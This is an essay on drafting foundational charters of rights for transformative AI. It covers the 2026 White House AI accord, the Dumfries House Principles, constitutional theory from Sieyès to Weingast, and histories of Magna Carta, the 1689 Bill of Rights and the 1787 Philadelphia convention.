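# Drafting new foundational charters of rights in response to transformative technology

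## What makes a charter foundational and how it differs from ordinary law

A foundational charter states basic rights or rules of government and is meant to stand above ordinary law. Magna Carta of 1215 and the United States Constitution of 1787 are familiar examples, and almost every country now has a written constitution of this type. Ordinary law is law that a legislature can make or repeal by its normal procedure, such as tax rates, speed limits and most of the rules people meet in daily life.

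In the autumn of 2026, two documents about artificial intelligence were likened to foundational charters. Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump called "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. In December, King Charles III launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace that became known as the "Machina Carta", a label that the news site Thesis9 traces to a newspaper, The Times, in *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Is either document a constitution?

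On paper, neither the Dumfries House Principles nor the White House accord is foundational, and their backers have more or less conceded this. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. According to the White House accord, its steps might one day go into "laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The steps are not law yet, and if Congress did enact them, they would become ordinary legislation, which the next Congress could repeal.

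Legal form does not by itself make a charter foundational. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 is formally an ordinary statute. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, yet it was in force during Stalin's terror. Theorists have looked for the source of a charter's foundational status in the authority of the people who made it, the difficulty of changing it, and the readiness of others to defend it.

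Anyone who wants a charter for transformative AI faces the same search. Transformative AI means AI able to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, hold much of the power in that field and have begun to help draft the rules. They are non-state actors, a term that also covers the unions, churches, campaign groups, experts and citizens' bodies that take part in drafting.

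### Charters, treaties, declarations and statutes

A statute is a single piece of ordinary legislation. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have ratified it. Ratification is the formal approval, after drafting, that brings a treaty or charter into effect. A declaration is a statement of principles or rights that creates no legal duty on adoption.

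| | Usual author | Approval | Rank | Enforcement | Ease of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational charter | A convention, an elected assembly, or a legislature acting under special rules | Large majority, referendum, or ratification by member states | Claims to stand above statutes | Courts, where they can set statutes aside; otherwise officials and citizens who insist on it | Usually hard |
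| Treaty | Governments | Signature, then ratification by each state | Binds states toward each other; rank at home varies | Pressure from other parties, sometimes a tribunal | Needs the other parties' consent, though many treaties allow a state to leave |
| Declaration | Anyone | Adoption or signature | None in law | Publicity and embarrassment | As easy as its authors wish |
| Statute | A sitting legislature | Simple majority | Below a charter, above regulations | Courts, regulators, police | Simple majority |

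The boundaries between the rows are not always sharp. A treaty can override a statute in the Netherlands, while in Britain it has no effect in the courts until Parliament legislates. But the first and last rows differ fairly clearly in most countries. *The Strategic Constitution* (Cooter, 2000), an economic study of constitutional law, describes two differences. A constitution is more general than most other laws, since it allocates powers to officials and recognizes fundamental rights, while most legislation regulates behavior or carries out policy. It also ranks higher, so it prevails when a statute conflicts with it.

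Drafting one right in three ways makes the differences easier to see. Suppose people want to be able to appeal to a human when a computer has decided something important about them.

A statute establishing a right to human review of automated decisions might run to several pages. It might give anyone refused a benefit, license or medical treatment by an automated system thirty days to demand that an official review the case. It might also require that the official have the power to reverse the decision, and impose a fine on the agency if it doesn't answer within sixty days.

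An ordinary law on automated decisions would probably be reduced to one sentence in a constitution: everyone has the right to appeal to a human being against an automated decision that seriously affects them. Drafters call this a difference in specificity, meaning how much detail a charter contains and how many subjects it covers.

The Dumfries House Principles, as Thesis9 summarizes them, already declare that people should be able to take their case to a human if AI has played a part in the most serious kinds of decisions, such as those about their health, schooling or treatment by the courts. The principles do not set a deadline, name an official or impose a fine.

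### Who has the authority to make one

The classic explanation of why a legislature cannot write a charter the way it writes a statute comes from Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a French clergyman. He gave it in his 1789 pamphlet on the Third Estate, the order of French commoners. The clergy, the nobility and the commoners were then quarreling over how their joint assembly should vote, and each order's share of power depended on the outcome. Sieyès thought the assembly could not settle this itself, because a body whose own constitution is in dispute has to assume the answer before it can vote on the question.

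Sieyès asked where an assembly's power comes from. In his account, individuals become a nation by deciding to live together. At first they run their common affairs directly, but when they grow too numerous and scattered, they hand part of the job to delegates, on conditions that make up the constitution. If the delegates could rewrite those conditions, they would be setting the limits of their own mandate, which Sieyès considered a contradiction in terms. He therefore held that constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, belongs to the nation. Legislatures, courts and ministries have constituted power, which the constitution grants and which they cannot use to change the terms of that grant.

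A nation of some 25 million people could not all assemble in one place, so Sieyès proposed that it choose extraordinary representatives for a limited time, solely to draft a constitution. He allowed that the same people might also sit in the ordinary legislature, as long as they held a separate mandate for each job.

A legislature that enacts the right of appeal as a statute, for example, uses constituted power and can later repeal the right. Placing the right beyond the legislature's reach requires a different kind of mandate, which the contributors to the Dumfries principles did not have. They were company participants and figures from government, academia and civil society who worked through confidential discussions, and no electorate had chosen them for the task.

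The theory's weak point is that nobody can observe a nation's will directly. Sieyès held that any procedure would do if the will was really the nation's, which allows anyone who can gather a large crowd to claim to speak for the people. In practice, observers rely instead on inclusion, which is how widely groups and the public take part in making a charter and in political life under it. Inclusion can be observed, but there is no clear threshold for how much is enough. The difficulty is worse for international texts, because the governments that negotiate them are themselves constituted powers and there is no world electorate to give them a mandate.

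Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, built a more historical version of the idea in *We the People* (1991). Ackerman argues that American citizens usually attend to their own lives and leave politicians to bargain among themselves, which he calls normal politics. On rare occasions, a movement persuades much of the public to take up a basic question, its opponents get a fair chance to fight back, and a majority that holds up over several elections settles the matter. He calls this constitutional politics and argues that its results should outrank those of normal politics because far more people gave them far more thought. He finds three such "constitutional moments" in American history: the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s.

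The New Deal is the awkward case because it produced no constitutional amendment on the powers at issue. Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of 48 states in 1936, and in 1937 the Supreme Court began to uphold the kind of economic laws it had been striking down. Ackerman reads this as an amendment by the people in everything except form. Critics reply that he could say so only because he was writing half a century later. A judge in 1937 had the election returns but no rule for telling a constitutional moment from an ordinary landslide. Ackerman himself classes the conservative movement of the 1980s under Ronald Reagan as a failed constitutional moment, though at the time it looked much like the ones that succeeded. If the test depends on whether a movement succeeds, it is of little use to people living through the events.

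Ackerman later suggested a procedure that would work in advance. A president would propose a change, Congress would approve it, and voters would then have to endorse it at two successive presidential elections. This would answer the objection, but it would also turn the constitutional moment back into an amendment rule, though a different one from the rule Americans have.

The same objection applies to claims about the present. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a handful of private firms are already writing a new constitution, because they train the models, own the infrastructure and alone revise the rules on who may use it. She may be right about how power is settling. But she uses "constitution" to mean how power is actually arranged, not a text that ranks above ordinary law. In 2026 it is also too early to know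 whether this arrangement is a founding or a passing phase of the market.

### Entrenchment and the hostile majority

Who writes a charter matters less if the next government can undo it. Entrenchment rules make a charter harder to change than ordinary law. The standard rule requires a two-thirds vote, and some constitutions also require a referendum, or two votes with an election in between.

Suppose a constitution requires 67 votes in a 100-seat parliament to pass an amendment. A party wins 55 seats and wants computers to make the final decisions on benefits, licenses and hospital waiting lists, because human reviewers are slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another.

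If the right of appeal is set by statute, the party can repeal it with 51 votes in an afternoon. It can also weaken the right without repealing it, by exempting tax cases this year and immigration cases the next, or by leaving the text unchanged and cutting the reviewing staff from 2,000 to 50, so that an appeal takes three years. Legislatures do adjust this right by ordinary votes. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has allowed people to demand human intervention in significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Britain kept that law when it left the Union, and in 2025 Parliament loosened the restrictions on automated decisions by an ordinary Act, though it kept the human review.

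Where the right is an entrenched clause, the same party is 12 votes short. If it abolishes human review by statute anyway, a court with the power to set statutes aside can refuse to apply the new law. So the party has to look for a way around:

- It can define "automated decision" so as to leave out any case in which an employee clicks a button to confirm what the computer proposed.
- It can wait for judges to retire and appoint friendlier ones.
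- It can check whether the 67-vote rule protects itself. If the drafters entrenched the rights but forgot the amendment rule, then 55 members can first lower the threshold to 51 and afterward repeal the clause at leisure.

Careful drafters also entrench the amendment rule, so that a legislature cannot first loosen the rule and then change the charter. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 goes further and puts a few principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment. That protection lasts only as long as the constitution itself. A government that can persuade people that the nation wants a new constitution can invoke Sieyès's argument that no procedure binds the nation.

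Where the right is a declaration, the hostile majority has nothing to repeal and no duty to evade. Ministers can keep praising the principles while their departments close the appeals office. The declaration still has the use that Thesis9 sees in the Dumfries text: campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it back at a company that welcomed it and then removed every route to a human. This has some value, mostly against people who mind embarrassment.

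Of these options, the entrenched clause is by far the best at holding off the 55, but it also holds off everyone else. With a threshold of 67, any 34 members can keep a clause that the other 66 regard as a mistake. This clause could become a mistake if, in ten years, the software makes fewer errors than the officials who review it, and appeals mostly replace correct decisions with wrong ones. A legislature could amend the statute within months, while the clause might stay for a generation. Entrenchment reduces flexibility, which is how easily a charter can adapt through amendment or reinterpretation. The clause's short wording helps somewhat, because a court can read "seriously affects" more narrowly as the machines improve. But the same loose wording let the hostile majority manipulate the meaning of "automated".

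### Whom a charter binds

The usual explanation for why people choose such a restraint draws on a story from Homer. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the story to analyze self-binding, in which a person foresees a moment of weakness and removes the dangerous option beforehand. A constitution looked like the same act on the scale of a society, with people deciding while calm to restrict what they may do in a panic.

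In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster retracted much of this. He now thought that framers mostly bind other people, whether rivals, successors or citizens not yet born. He had come to agree with the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people try to bind only others. Elster also came to doubt that a constitution can hold a society as a rope holds a man, because the rope holds Ulysses whatever he wants, while a society has nothing outside itself to hold it. Sieyès made nearly the same point in 1789, arguing that a nation's contract with itself has the same will on both sides, and that this will can release itself whenever it likes.

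Legislators who entrench a right to appeal a computer's decision on a benefits claim may expect to lose the coming election. Few of them will ever have such a claim themselves. The right would restrict the incoming ministers, along with agencies and companies that would rather not pay for reviewers. That doesn't make the clause a bad one, and plenty of good rights began as protection against political opponents. But it does undercut the claim that later generations should respect a charter because "we" agreed to it.

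Voluntary company pledges come closer to real self-binding than most constitutions do, and they show its weakness, which is that the party that binds itself can also release itself. Stanger's example is Facebook, which set up an Oversight Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for its content decisions and eventually put more than $200 million into it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also controls what the overseer may do and how long it lasts. In the terms used above, Facebook's speech rules had a court of sorts but were not entrenched against the company, the one party they were supposed to restrain.

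### Why anyone keeps to it

Courts and police can enforce an ordinary contract, but a charter is supposed to restrain the people who command the police. Courts help, but a judge who rules against a government still depends on officials to carry out the ruling. Because no higher authority can compel the parties to keep a charter, it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in their interest to defend it.

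The standard model of how this can happen comes from Weingast (2014), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, first published in 1997. He treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, which each hold 8. The ruler can respect both or take 3 from one of them. The groups then decide separately whether to challenge the ruler. Each group that joins a challenge loses 1, and the challenge succeeds only if both join, in which case the victim gets its 3 back and the ruler loses power. If the ruler takes 3 from A, the groups end up as follows.

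| | B stands aside | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | A has 5, B has 8 | A has 5, B has 7 |
| A challenges | A has 4, B has 8 | A has 7, B has 7 |

Whatever A does, B has 8 if it stands aside and 7 if it fights. A can work out that B will stand aside, and challenging the ruler alone would leave A with 4 instead of 5, so A gives in. The ruler keeps the 3 it took from A. If the game ends there, a charter makes no difference, because B would still have to give up 1 to protect A's property.

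The prospect of being next changes B's mind. Suppose the game repeats every year, and once either group has failed to help, neither trusts the other again and the ruler takes 3 a year from one of them, with even odds on which. B now expects to lose 1.5 a year from next year on, whereas by joining the challenge it would lose 1, once. If B values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the future losses are worth 1.5 × *d* / (1 − *d*) today, which exceeds 1 when *d* is above 0.4. Even a selfish B would therefore join if it cared about next year more than two fifths as much as about this one.

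The ruler can respond by promising B that only A will ever suffer. If B fully believes this, its expected losses fall to zero and it stands aside again. Weingast mentions in his abstract asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve in a decentralized way, and the favored group's position is one of them. But the promise has to be very credible. With *d* at 0.9, B should still join A if it sees even a 4 percent chance each year of being the victim.

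The two groups must also know when to act. A ruler who takes 3 will seldom call it theft, and will instead call it an emergency levy or a correction to the rolls. If A sees a violation but B sees a tax, B will stay home even without a selfish motive. A therefore has to guess what B will do. Ignoring future payoffs, A gets 7 from a challenge that B joins, 4 from one that B does not, and 5 from giving in, so A should challenge the ruler only if it thinks the chance of B joining is above one in three. Two groups that would both gain from resisting together can still fail to act because each doubts that the other will join.

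An agreed written limit helps here. If both groups have accepted in advance that no levy is lawful without a vote of the assembly, both can recognize a levy without a vote as a violation, and each knows that the other can too. Each group therefore expects more support from the other. The ruler can foresee this and does better to leave the 3 alone. In equilibrium nobody has to challenge anyone, which is why a working charter can appear to enforce itself. The ruler may even welcome the limit, because a leader who can break any promise has trouble recruiting supporters, who know that they may go unpaid once the leader has won.

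On this view, a charter's wording affects whether people can agree that it has been broken, which lawyers' arguments about rank tend to miss. Suppose the government abolishes human review for people who claim benefits but keeps it for small businesses that need licenses. Under the Dumfries heading, "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", the two groups can disagree in good faith about whether a lost housing benefit is an ultimate stake. They can't really disagree under a rule that any refusal goes, within thirty days, to a named official who has the power to reverse it, because they can check whether the official exists. A detailed statute may therefore rally people better than a lofty clause, until 51 members repeal it. Drafters who want a rule that rallies people and is also hard to repeal would have to entrench a short, checkable core (thirty days, a human, the power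 to reverse) and leave the rest to legislation.

In the model, groups are protected only if their resistance can hurt the ruler, and a small or despised minority may have nothing to withhold. The majority then has a reason to defend the minority only as far as it fears being next. Transformative AI could put many more people in the minority's position. Joint challenges have worked because rulers needed soldiers, clerks, taxpayers and workers, who could refuse. If machines come to do most of that work, a challenge by both groups may no longer succeed. A's payoff in the bottom right corner of the table would then fall from 7 to 4, even if the charter clearly states the limits on the ruler.

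## England: Magna Carta and the Bill of Rights of 1689

The barons who rebelled against King John of England in 1215 were well placed to hurt him because they had castles and armed followers, and he had run out of money. He had lost Normandy to the king of France in 1204. *Magna Carta 1215* (Carpenter, 2018) recounts that John then tripled his revenues over ten years to pay for winning it back, taking hostages and seizing land without legal process. The reconquest failed in 1214. The barons demanded that John renew the promises of good government that Henry I had made in a charter of 1100, and on 3 May 1215 they renounced their allegiance to him.

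Two weeks later the City of London joined them. Its merchants were tired of John's taxes and of French wars that blocked their trade. Losing the capital forced John to negotiate. Stephen Langton, the archbishop of Canterbury, worked for a settlement. Pope Innocent III was formally John's overlord, because in 1213 John had surrendered his kingdom to the papacy and received it back for an annual rent of 1,000 marks.

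### The bargain at Runnymede

In *Magna Carta*, Nicholas Vincent stresses that the charter was a peace treaty. King John and the rebels met in a meadow between his castle at Windsor and the bridge at Staines, on the sort of boundary land where medieval enemies usually held talks. John probably sealed a draft on 10 June. It already contained the great majority of the final terms, as Vincent notes in *The Articles of the Barons and Runnymede*.

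Magna Carta bears the date 15 June, but the two sides did not declare peace until 19 June. James Holt's *Magna Carta* (1965), which long dominated the field, concluded that they settled the terms only on the 19th. *The Date of Magna Carta* (Carpenter, 2015) defends the 15th and attributes the delay to discontent among the rebels. The baronial negotiators had given way on control of the royal castles, on an explicit ban on appeals to the pope, and on the fee a baron's heir paid to inherit, which stayed at £100 instead of falling to the 100 marks (about £67) they wanted. Some northern barons went home and resumed fighting. Carpenter's account is a reconstruction, but it explains both dates. It also implies that many rebels disliked the deal from the start.

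The charter granted the church its freedom, London its liberties, and widows the right not to be forced into remarriage. The king could no longer imprison, dispossess or exile a free man without "the lawful judgment of his peers" or the law of the land. Unfree peasants, perhaps half the population, did not formally share in these liberties, and lords could still evict them at will. Even so, Carpenter rejects the view that the charter merely served selfish barons. Its limits on the king's local officials helped the unfree too, and he thinks it would never have survived without that broader appeal.

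### Twenty-five barons over a king

Most of the charter's clauses listed things the king must or must not do. Clause 61, the security clause, dealt with what would happen if he broke his word. In the translation by The Magna Carta Project, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The barons choose twenty-five of their number, who swear to uphold the charter.
2. If the king or his officials break it, four of the twenty-five hear of the offense and ask him to put it right.
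3. He has forty days. If he does nothing, the four take the case to the rest, who decide by a majority of those present.
4. The twenty-five, together with "the commune of the whole land", seize the king's castles, lands and possessions until they judge that he has made amends. They must spare the king, the queen and their children, and afterward they obey him as before.

Medieval lords routinely seized a tenant's goods to make him answer a complaint. The clause applied this remedy to the king, who had no lord in England to use it against him. It also directly addressed the coordination problem in Weingast's model by settling in advance who would declare a violation, when resistance would begin and when it would stop. John had to order reluctant subjects to swear that they would join the resistance.

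But a ruler also needs a reason to keep the bargain rather than fight, and clause 61 gave John very little. The twenty-five, who included the mayor of London, were his opponents, and they would judge their own complaints. Their only sanction was to seize castles, which is hard to distinguish from civil war, and the barons faced no similar penalty. Under a side agreement, the barons kept London until 15 August, or longer if John had not by then restored what the twenty-five decided he owed. In *Magna Carta and Peace*, Vincent finds it remarkable how rigidly the terms bound the king while leaving the barons free.

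Both sides soon broke their commitments. The barons refused to hand back London, and John refused to dismiss his foreign constables. On 24 August, ten weeks after the date on the charter, the pope declared it "null and void for ever". He wrote that the barons had acted as both judges and executors in their own case and had forced John's consent by violence and fear. He forbade John to observe the charter even if John wanted to.

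The dates suggest that the pope's annulment of Magna Carta did not cause the war. Vincent (2015), in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215*, estimates that letters took four to five weeks to travel between Rome and England, so the annulment would have arrived shortly after 20 September. Royal letters already described England as at war on 5 September. The same correspondence shows that the pope had first brought into the negotiations the idea of judgment by one's peers under the law of the land, which became the most famous phrase in the charter he annulled.

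### Sold, and sold again

By the spring of 1216, nobody with power wanted Magna Carta. The rebels had offered the crown to Louis, the French king's son, who landed in May and said nothing about the charter. King John died in October, leaving a nine-year-old heir, Henry III, whose guardians controlled less than half the country. They reissued the charter in Henry's name in November to win barons back from Louis.

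The guardians cut about a third of the text, including clause 61 and the rule that taxes needed consent, leaving terms a king could accept. The pope's representative sealed it barely a year after the pope had condemned the original. The guardians issued it again in 1217 as part of the peace that ended the war.

The decisive version came in 1225, when Henry wanted a large tax. The bishops and barons granted him a fifteenth of the value of people's movable goods, and he granted the charter in return. Ambler, in *Stephen Langton*, points out that nobody could then suggest the barons had extracted it by force. The payment therefore removed the objection the pope had relied on in 1215. The 1225 text became law, and later admirers who invoke Magna Carta, including whoever coined "Machina Carta", owe more to Henry's charter than to John's.

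After clause 61 was dropped, the church enforced the charter with the threat of excommunication. Langton pronounced a sentence of excommunication on anyone who violated it, including the king's officers, and later bishops renewed the sentence. This was a weaker threat than the loss of castles, but bishops could make it without starting a war. The Henry III Fine Rolls Project's *Fine of the Month* (2011) describes the ceremony of 1253, when the archbishop and thirteen other bishops pronounced the sentence before the king in Westminster Hall and threw down their candles. Because the penalty was automatic, ordinary people had to know the rules to keep their souls safe. *Magna Carta, canon law and pastoral care* argues that this is why the clergy worked so hard to publicize every clause.

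Publicity had helped the charter from the beginning. In 1215 its supporters apparently sent official copies to cathedrals and kept them away from the sheriffs, whose powers it restricted. Carpenter suspects the sheriffs would have burned it. Unofficial copies spread too, so much of the political class already knew the charter when Henry III's guardians revived it.

Kings repeatedly confirmed the charter up to 1300, often when they were short of money. The charter was partly responsible for the shortage, because it closed off many of the king's arbitrary sources of income. This made him depend on general taxes, which he had to request from assemblies that increasingly included representatives of the counties and towns. Clause 61 had tried to secure the king's good behavior once and for all, but the assemblies could ask for something in return whenever later kings needed money, which gave subjects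 repeated chances to restate the terms.

Historians disagree about how much good Magna Carta did. Carpenter thinks it marked a real change from lawless to lawful rule. Vincent finds no sign that later medieval England was better governed than its neighbors, and observes that the English became notorious for deposing and killing their kings. The two largely agree about taxation, though, so the charter's effect on taxation seems the safest practical effect to claim for it.

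### What the lawyers made of it

Repeated confirmation kept Magna Carta on the statute book, but Baker (2017), in *The reinvention of Magna Carta 1216-1616*, judges it largely ineffective in practice between the fourteenth century and the sixteenth. Lawyers then rediscovered chapter 29 of the 1225 version, which combined the promises of lawful judgment and of justice without sale or delay. In 1587 alone, eight reported cases cited it.

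Chapter 29 had stated a right without a procedure for enforcing it. Sir Edward Coke, the leading lawyer of the next generation, found one in habeas corpus, which was then a royal order to bring a prisoner before the king's judges. The order served mainly to move prisoners from one authority's custody to another's, but the jailer had to state the cause of detention, which let the judges examine it. As Garnett shows in *Sir Edward Coke’s resurrection of Magna Carta*, Coke argued in a private memorandum of 1604 that a subject could use this order to contest imprisonment by the king himself.

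Charles I tested the idea in 1627 by jailing men who refused to pay a forced loan. Their lawyers relied on habeas corpus and chapter 29 of Magna Carta. When Parliament took up the cause the next year, Charles offered to confirm the charter again if Parliament asked for nothing new. Evidently he could tolerate the old words but feared a new interpretation of them. The Commons insisted on the Petition of Right, which linked the charter to habeas corpus in writing, and he grudgingly assented.

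Coke's history was partly false. He traced the charter back to immemorial English law, relying on texts falsely presented as older than the Norman Conquest of 1066. The story was still useful because it let opponents of the king claim to be restoring old law, which was much safer than admitting that they were making new law. Charles took it seriously enough to have Coke's papers searched as Coke lay dying in 1634, and to break open the trunk that held them himself.

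### A convention without a king

The next settlement was based on the same argument. James II, Charles's Catholic son, claimed the power to suspend Acts of Parliament and kept a large standing army in peacetime. Leading English politicians invited James's Protestant son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene, and he landed with a Dutch army in November 1688. James fled to France in December, having dropped the Great Seal into the Thames on his first attempt to leave.

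This created a legal problem, because only a monarch could summon a parliament. Peers, former members of the Commons and London's leaders asked William to call a convention instead. Voters elected its lower house in the ordinary way, and the convention met on 22 January 1689. After some argument over the wording, the two houses agreed that James had "abdicated" and that the throne was vacant.

Before filling the vacant throne, the Commons drew up a list of grievances. The first version had more than twenty heads, some of which needed new laws. Members dropped most of the new demands, partly because they were in a hurry and partly because William was known to dislike new limits on the crown he expected to receive. The final Declaration of Rights presented thirteen claims as ancient rights. These included claims that the king could not suspend laws, raise money or keep a peacetime army without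 Parliament's consent, and that no court could question what members said in debate.

On 13 February, in the Banqueting House at Whitehall, a clerk read the declaration to William and his wife Mary. The Marquess of Halifax then offered them the crown, and they accepted. Historians still argue over whether the declaration was a condition of the offer. Its wording did not make it one, but the decision to read it first left little doubt that those offering the crown expected the couple to abide by it. The bargain was much better balanced than the one at Runnymede, because William gained a throne and no one had to seize his castles to enforce the terms.

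To give the declaration legal force, the convention turned itself into a parliament with William's assent. In December 1689 it enacted the text as the Bill of Rights, with additions barring Catholics from the throne. The reasoning was circular, since a convention with doubtful authority had made William king, and his assent then made the convention a parliament. A regularly summoned parliament confirmed the convention's Acts in 1690. Sieyès would have objected that the convention's members had no special mandate to write a constitution, and they did not claim one.

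Much of the enforcement again came from the king's need for money. William was soon fighting France, and the Commons granted him the customs revenue for only four years, whereas earlier kings had usually received it for life. Parliament also authorized military discipline only for short periods, so a king who stopped calling parliaments would lose the legal power to discipline his soldiers. Parliament has met every year since 1689.

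Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders noticed the change, citing the rise in government debt from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades afterward. Lenders may have trusted the new arrangements less than North and Weingast supposed, or at least taken longer to trust them.

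### Constitutional statutes

The Bill of Rights is not entrenched, and Parliament has amended it several times. In 1996 it let members waive the protection for their speech in libel cases, and in 2015 it repealed the waiver. In 2013 it allowed heirs to the throne to marry Catholics. Magna Carta has lost more of its provisions, and only a few are still in force. Its ban on fish weirs in the Thames lasted until 1970.

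The core of the Bill of Rights of 1689 survived because later institutions were built on it. The monarch's title, the annual budget and free debate in Parliament all depend on it, and a party that expects to be in opposition one day has good reason to keep it. For most of three centuries, its special standing came from political habit, and judges had no separate legal category for it.

That changed with the case of Steve Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer who was convicted for selling bananas by the pound after metric rules had come in under the European Communities Act 1972. His lawyers argued that a 1985 Act permitting pounds and ounces had cut back the 1972 Act's power to impose metric units. They relied on implied repeal, the doctrine that when two Acts conflict, the later one prevails even if it doesn't mention the earlier.

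In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws found no real conflict between the European Communities Act 1972 and the Weights and Measures Act 1985. He added that constitutional statutes are immune from implied repeal. Under his test, a statute is constitutional if it shapes the relationship between citizen and state in a general way, or if it enlarges or reduces fundamental rights. He named Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights and the 1972 Act as examples. Parliament can still repeal such a statute by a simple majority, but it has to make its intention clear. In 2014 two Supreme Court judges, Lords Neuberger and Mance, gave a similar list in a case about a high-speed railway.

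The doctrine would stop a government from abolishing the right to appeal a computer's decision by accident, or through a vague phrase deep in a bill about something else. Drafters could not be sure of even this limited protection, because judges decide which statutes qualify, usually long after enactment.

Two later episodes show how weak the protection is. In 2018 Parliament expressly repealed the 1972 Act, one of Laws's own examples, by an ordinary statute. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that post-Brexit trade rules for Northern Ireland breached the Acts of Union of 1800, which had promised equal terms of trade across the kingdom. The newer legislation did not mention the Acts of Union. It provided only that every other enactment took effect subject to it, and the court held that those general words were enough to override them.

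## The United States and France, 1787 to 1791

English kings granted charters when they ran short of money, and a shortage of money also led to the next two foundings. In 1787 the United States Congress could not pay its war debts, and two years later the king of France was close to bankruptcy. An assembly met in each country to deal with the problem and wrote a constitution that its conveners had not asked for. The American constitution is still in force, while the French one lasted less than eleven months. The declaration of rights that the French assembly wrote first is still binding law in France.

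Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) draws most heavily on these two assemblies to explain framers' choices. Elster sorted their motives into interest, passion and reason. Interest is whatever a delegate, his group or his institution stands to gain. Passion includes sudden emotions such as fear, lasting ones such as prejudice against a minority, and vanity, which he found mattered more than one might expect. Reason, in his sense, is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights.

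An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, because people pursuing their own interests usually talk as if they were guided by reason. A large party that would gain seats under majority voting will say that the country needs stable government, while a small party will call for proportional representation in the name of democracy. Elster doesn't conclude that all such talk is fake, since appealing to the public interest would gain people nothing if nobody ever cared about it.

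He also separates arguing from bargaining. Delegates argue when they try to change one another's minds with reasons, and they bargain when they use promises and threats. They often promise a vote on one issue in return for a vote on another. Their threats usually rely on a force outside the assembly, such as an army, a crowd or a foreign ally, and speakers tend to soften them into warnings about events they say they can't control.

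Every assembly also works under upstream limits, set by whoever convenes it and chooses its members, and downstream limits, set by whoever must approve the result. Elster found that assemblies often ignore both. The old regime is part of the problem they have met to solve, so they see little reason to obey its instructions.

### A mandate to revise

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could not tax. It asked the states for money, but they mostly failed to send it. Amending the Articles required every state legislature to agree, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a 5 percent duty on imports that would have paid the debt. New York blocked a second version in 1786. Britain kept forts on American soil and Spain closed the lower Mississippi to American boats, and Congress had almost no army to oppose them. In autumn 1786, indebted farmers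 in western Massachusetts began shutting down the courts, and in January 1787 they marched on the federal arsenal at Springfield. A state force, funded partly by Boston merchants, put down the rising, which became known as Shays' Rebellion.

The convention grew out of a failed meeting about trade. Virginia had invited the states to Annapolis, in Maryland, for September 1786, and only twelve commissioners from five states turned up. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024) reproduces what they did next. They declined to discuss trade with so few states present. But New Jersey had allowed its men to consider "other important matters" as well, and the twelve called this an improvement on the original plan. In a report that Alexander Hamilton drafted, they asked all the states to send delegates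 to Philadelphia in May, conceding that they might seem to be exceeding their appointment. (Some people now want to copy this sequence for AI.)

Congress hesitated until 21 February 1787, when it endorsed a convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to the Actions of the States in Calling for a Convention* (2024) documents doubts about the convention's legality even among supporters of stronger government. John Jay, who ran foreign affairs for Congress, did not think state legislatures could authorize anyone to alter a constitution. He wanted the people of each state to elect conventions for that purpose, and Sieyès published a similar argument in France two years later. George Washington conceded that the planned convention might not be legal "in strict propriety", but thought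 the strictly constitutional route would produce nothing. The majority in Rhode Island's legislature agreed with Jay and refused to send delegates. Their argument was respectable, but it also suited the state's interests, because Rhode Island was paying off its debts in depreciated paper money.

By Elster's count, the delegates broke their instructions in three ways. They wrote a new constitution instead of revising the old one, sent it to state conventions instead of legislatures, and let nine states bring it into effect instead of thirteen. The Independence Institute's *Who Called the Constitutional Convention?* disputes the first charge, noting that seven states had agreed to take part on terms granting wide powers before Congress acted. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Ratification Clause*, eight of the twelve delegations had the broad Annapolis terms and four had the narrower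 terms set by Congress. This is a fair defense of writing a new text but not of the nine-state rule, because the Annapolis report had asked for approval by Congress and then by every state legislature.

### Behind closed curtains

Fifty-five delegates attended the Constitutional Convention at one time or another. The rules they adopted at the start, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*, forbade them to publish or pass on anything said in session. They also refused to record votes by name, after Rufus King of Massachusetts warned that members would often change their minds and fill the minutes with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that a man would find it harder to abandon a position once it was recorded. Delegates could reopen any question on a day's notice.

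Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, called the convention's secrecy an "abominable" precedent. James Madison defended it for the rest of his life, saying that public debate would not have produced a constitution. In Elster's terms, the delegates used reason against their own passion, because they knew that vanity would make them stick to whatever they had said in front of an audience.

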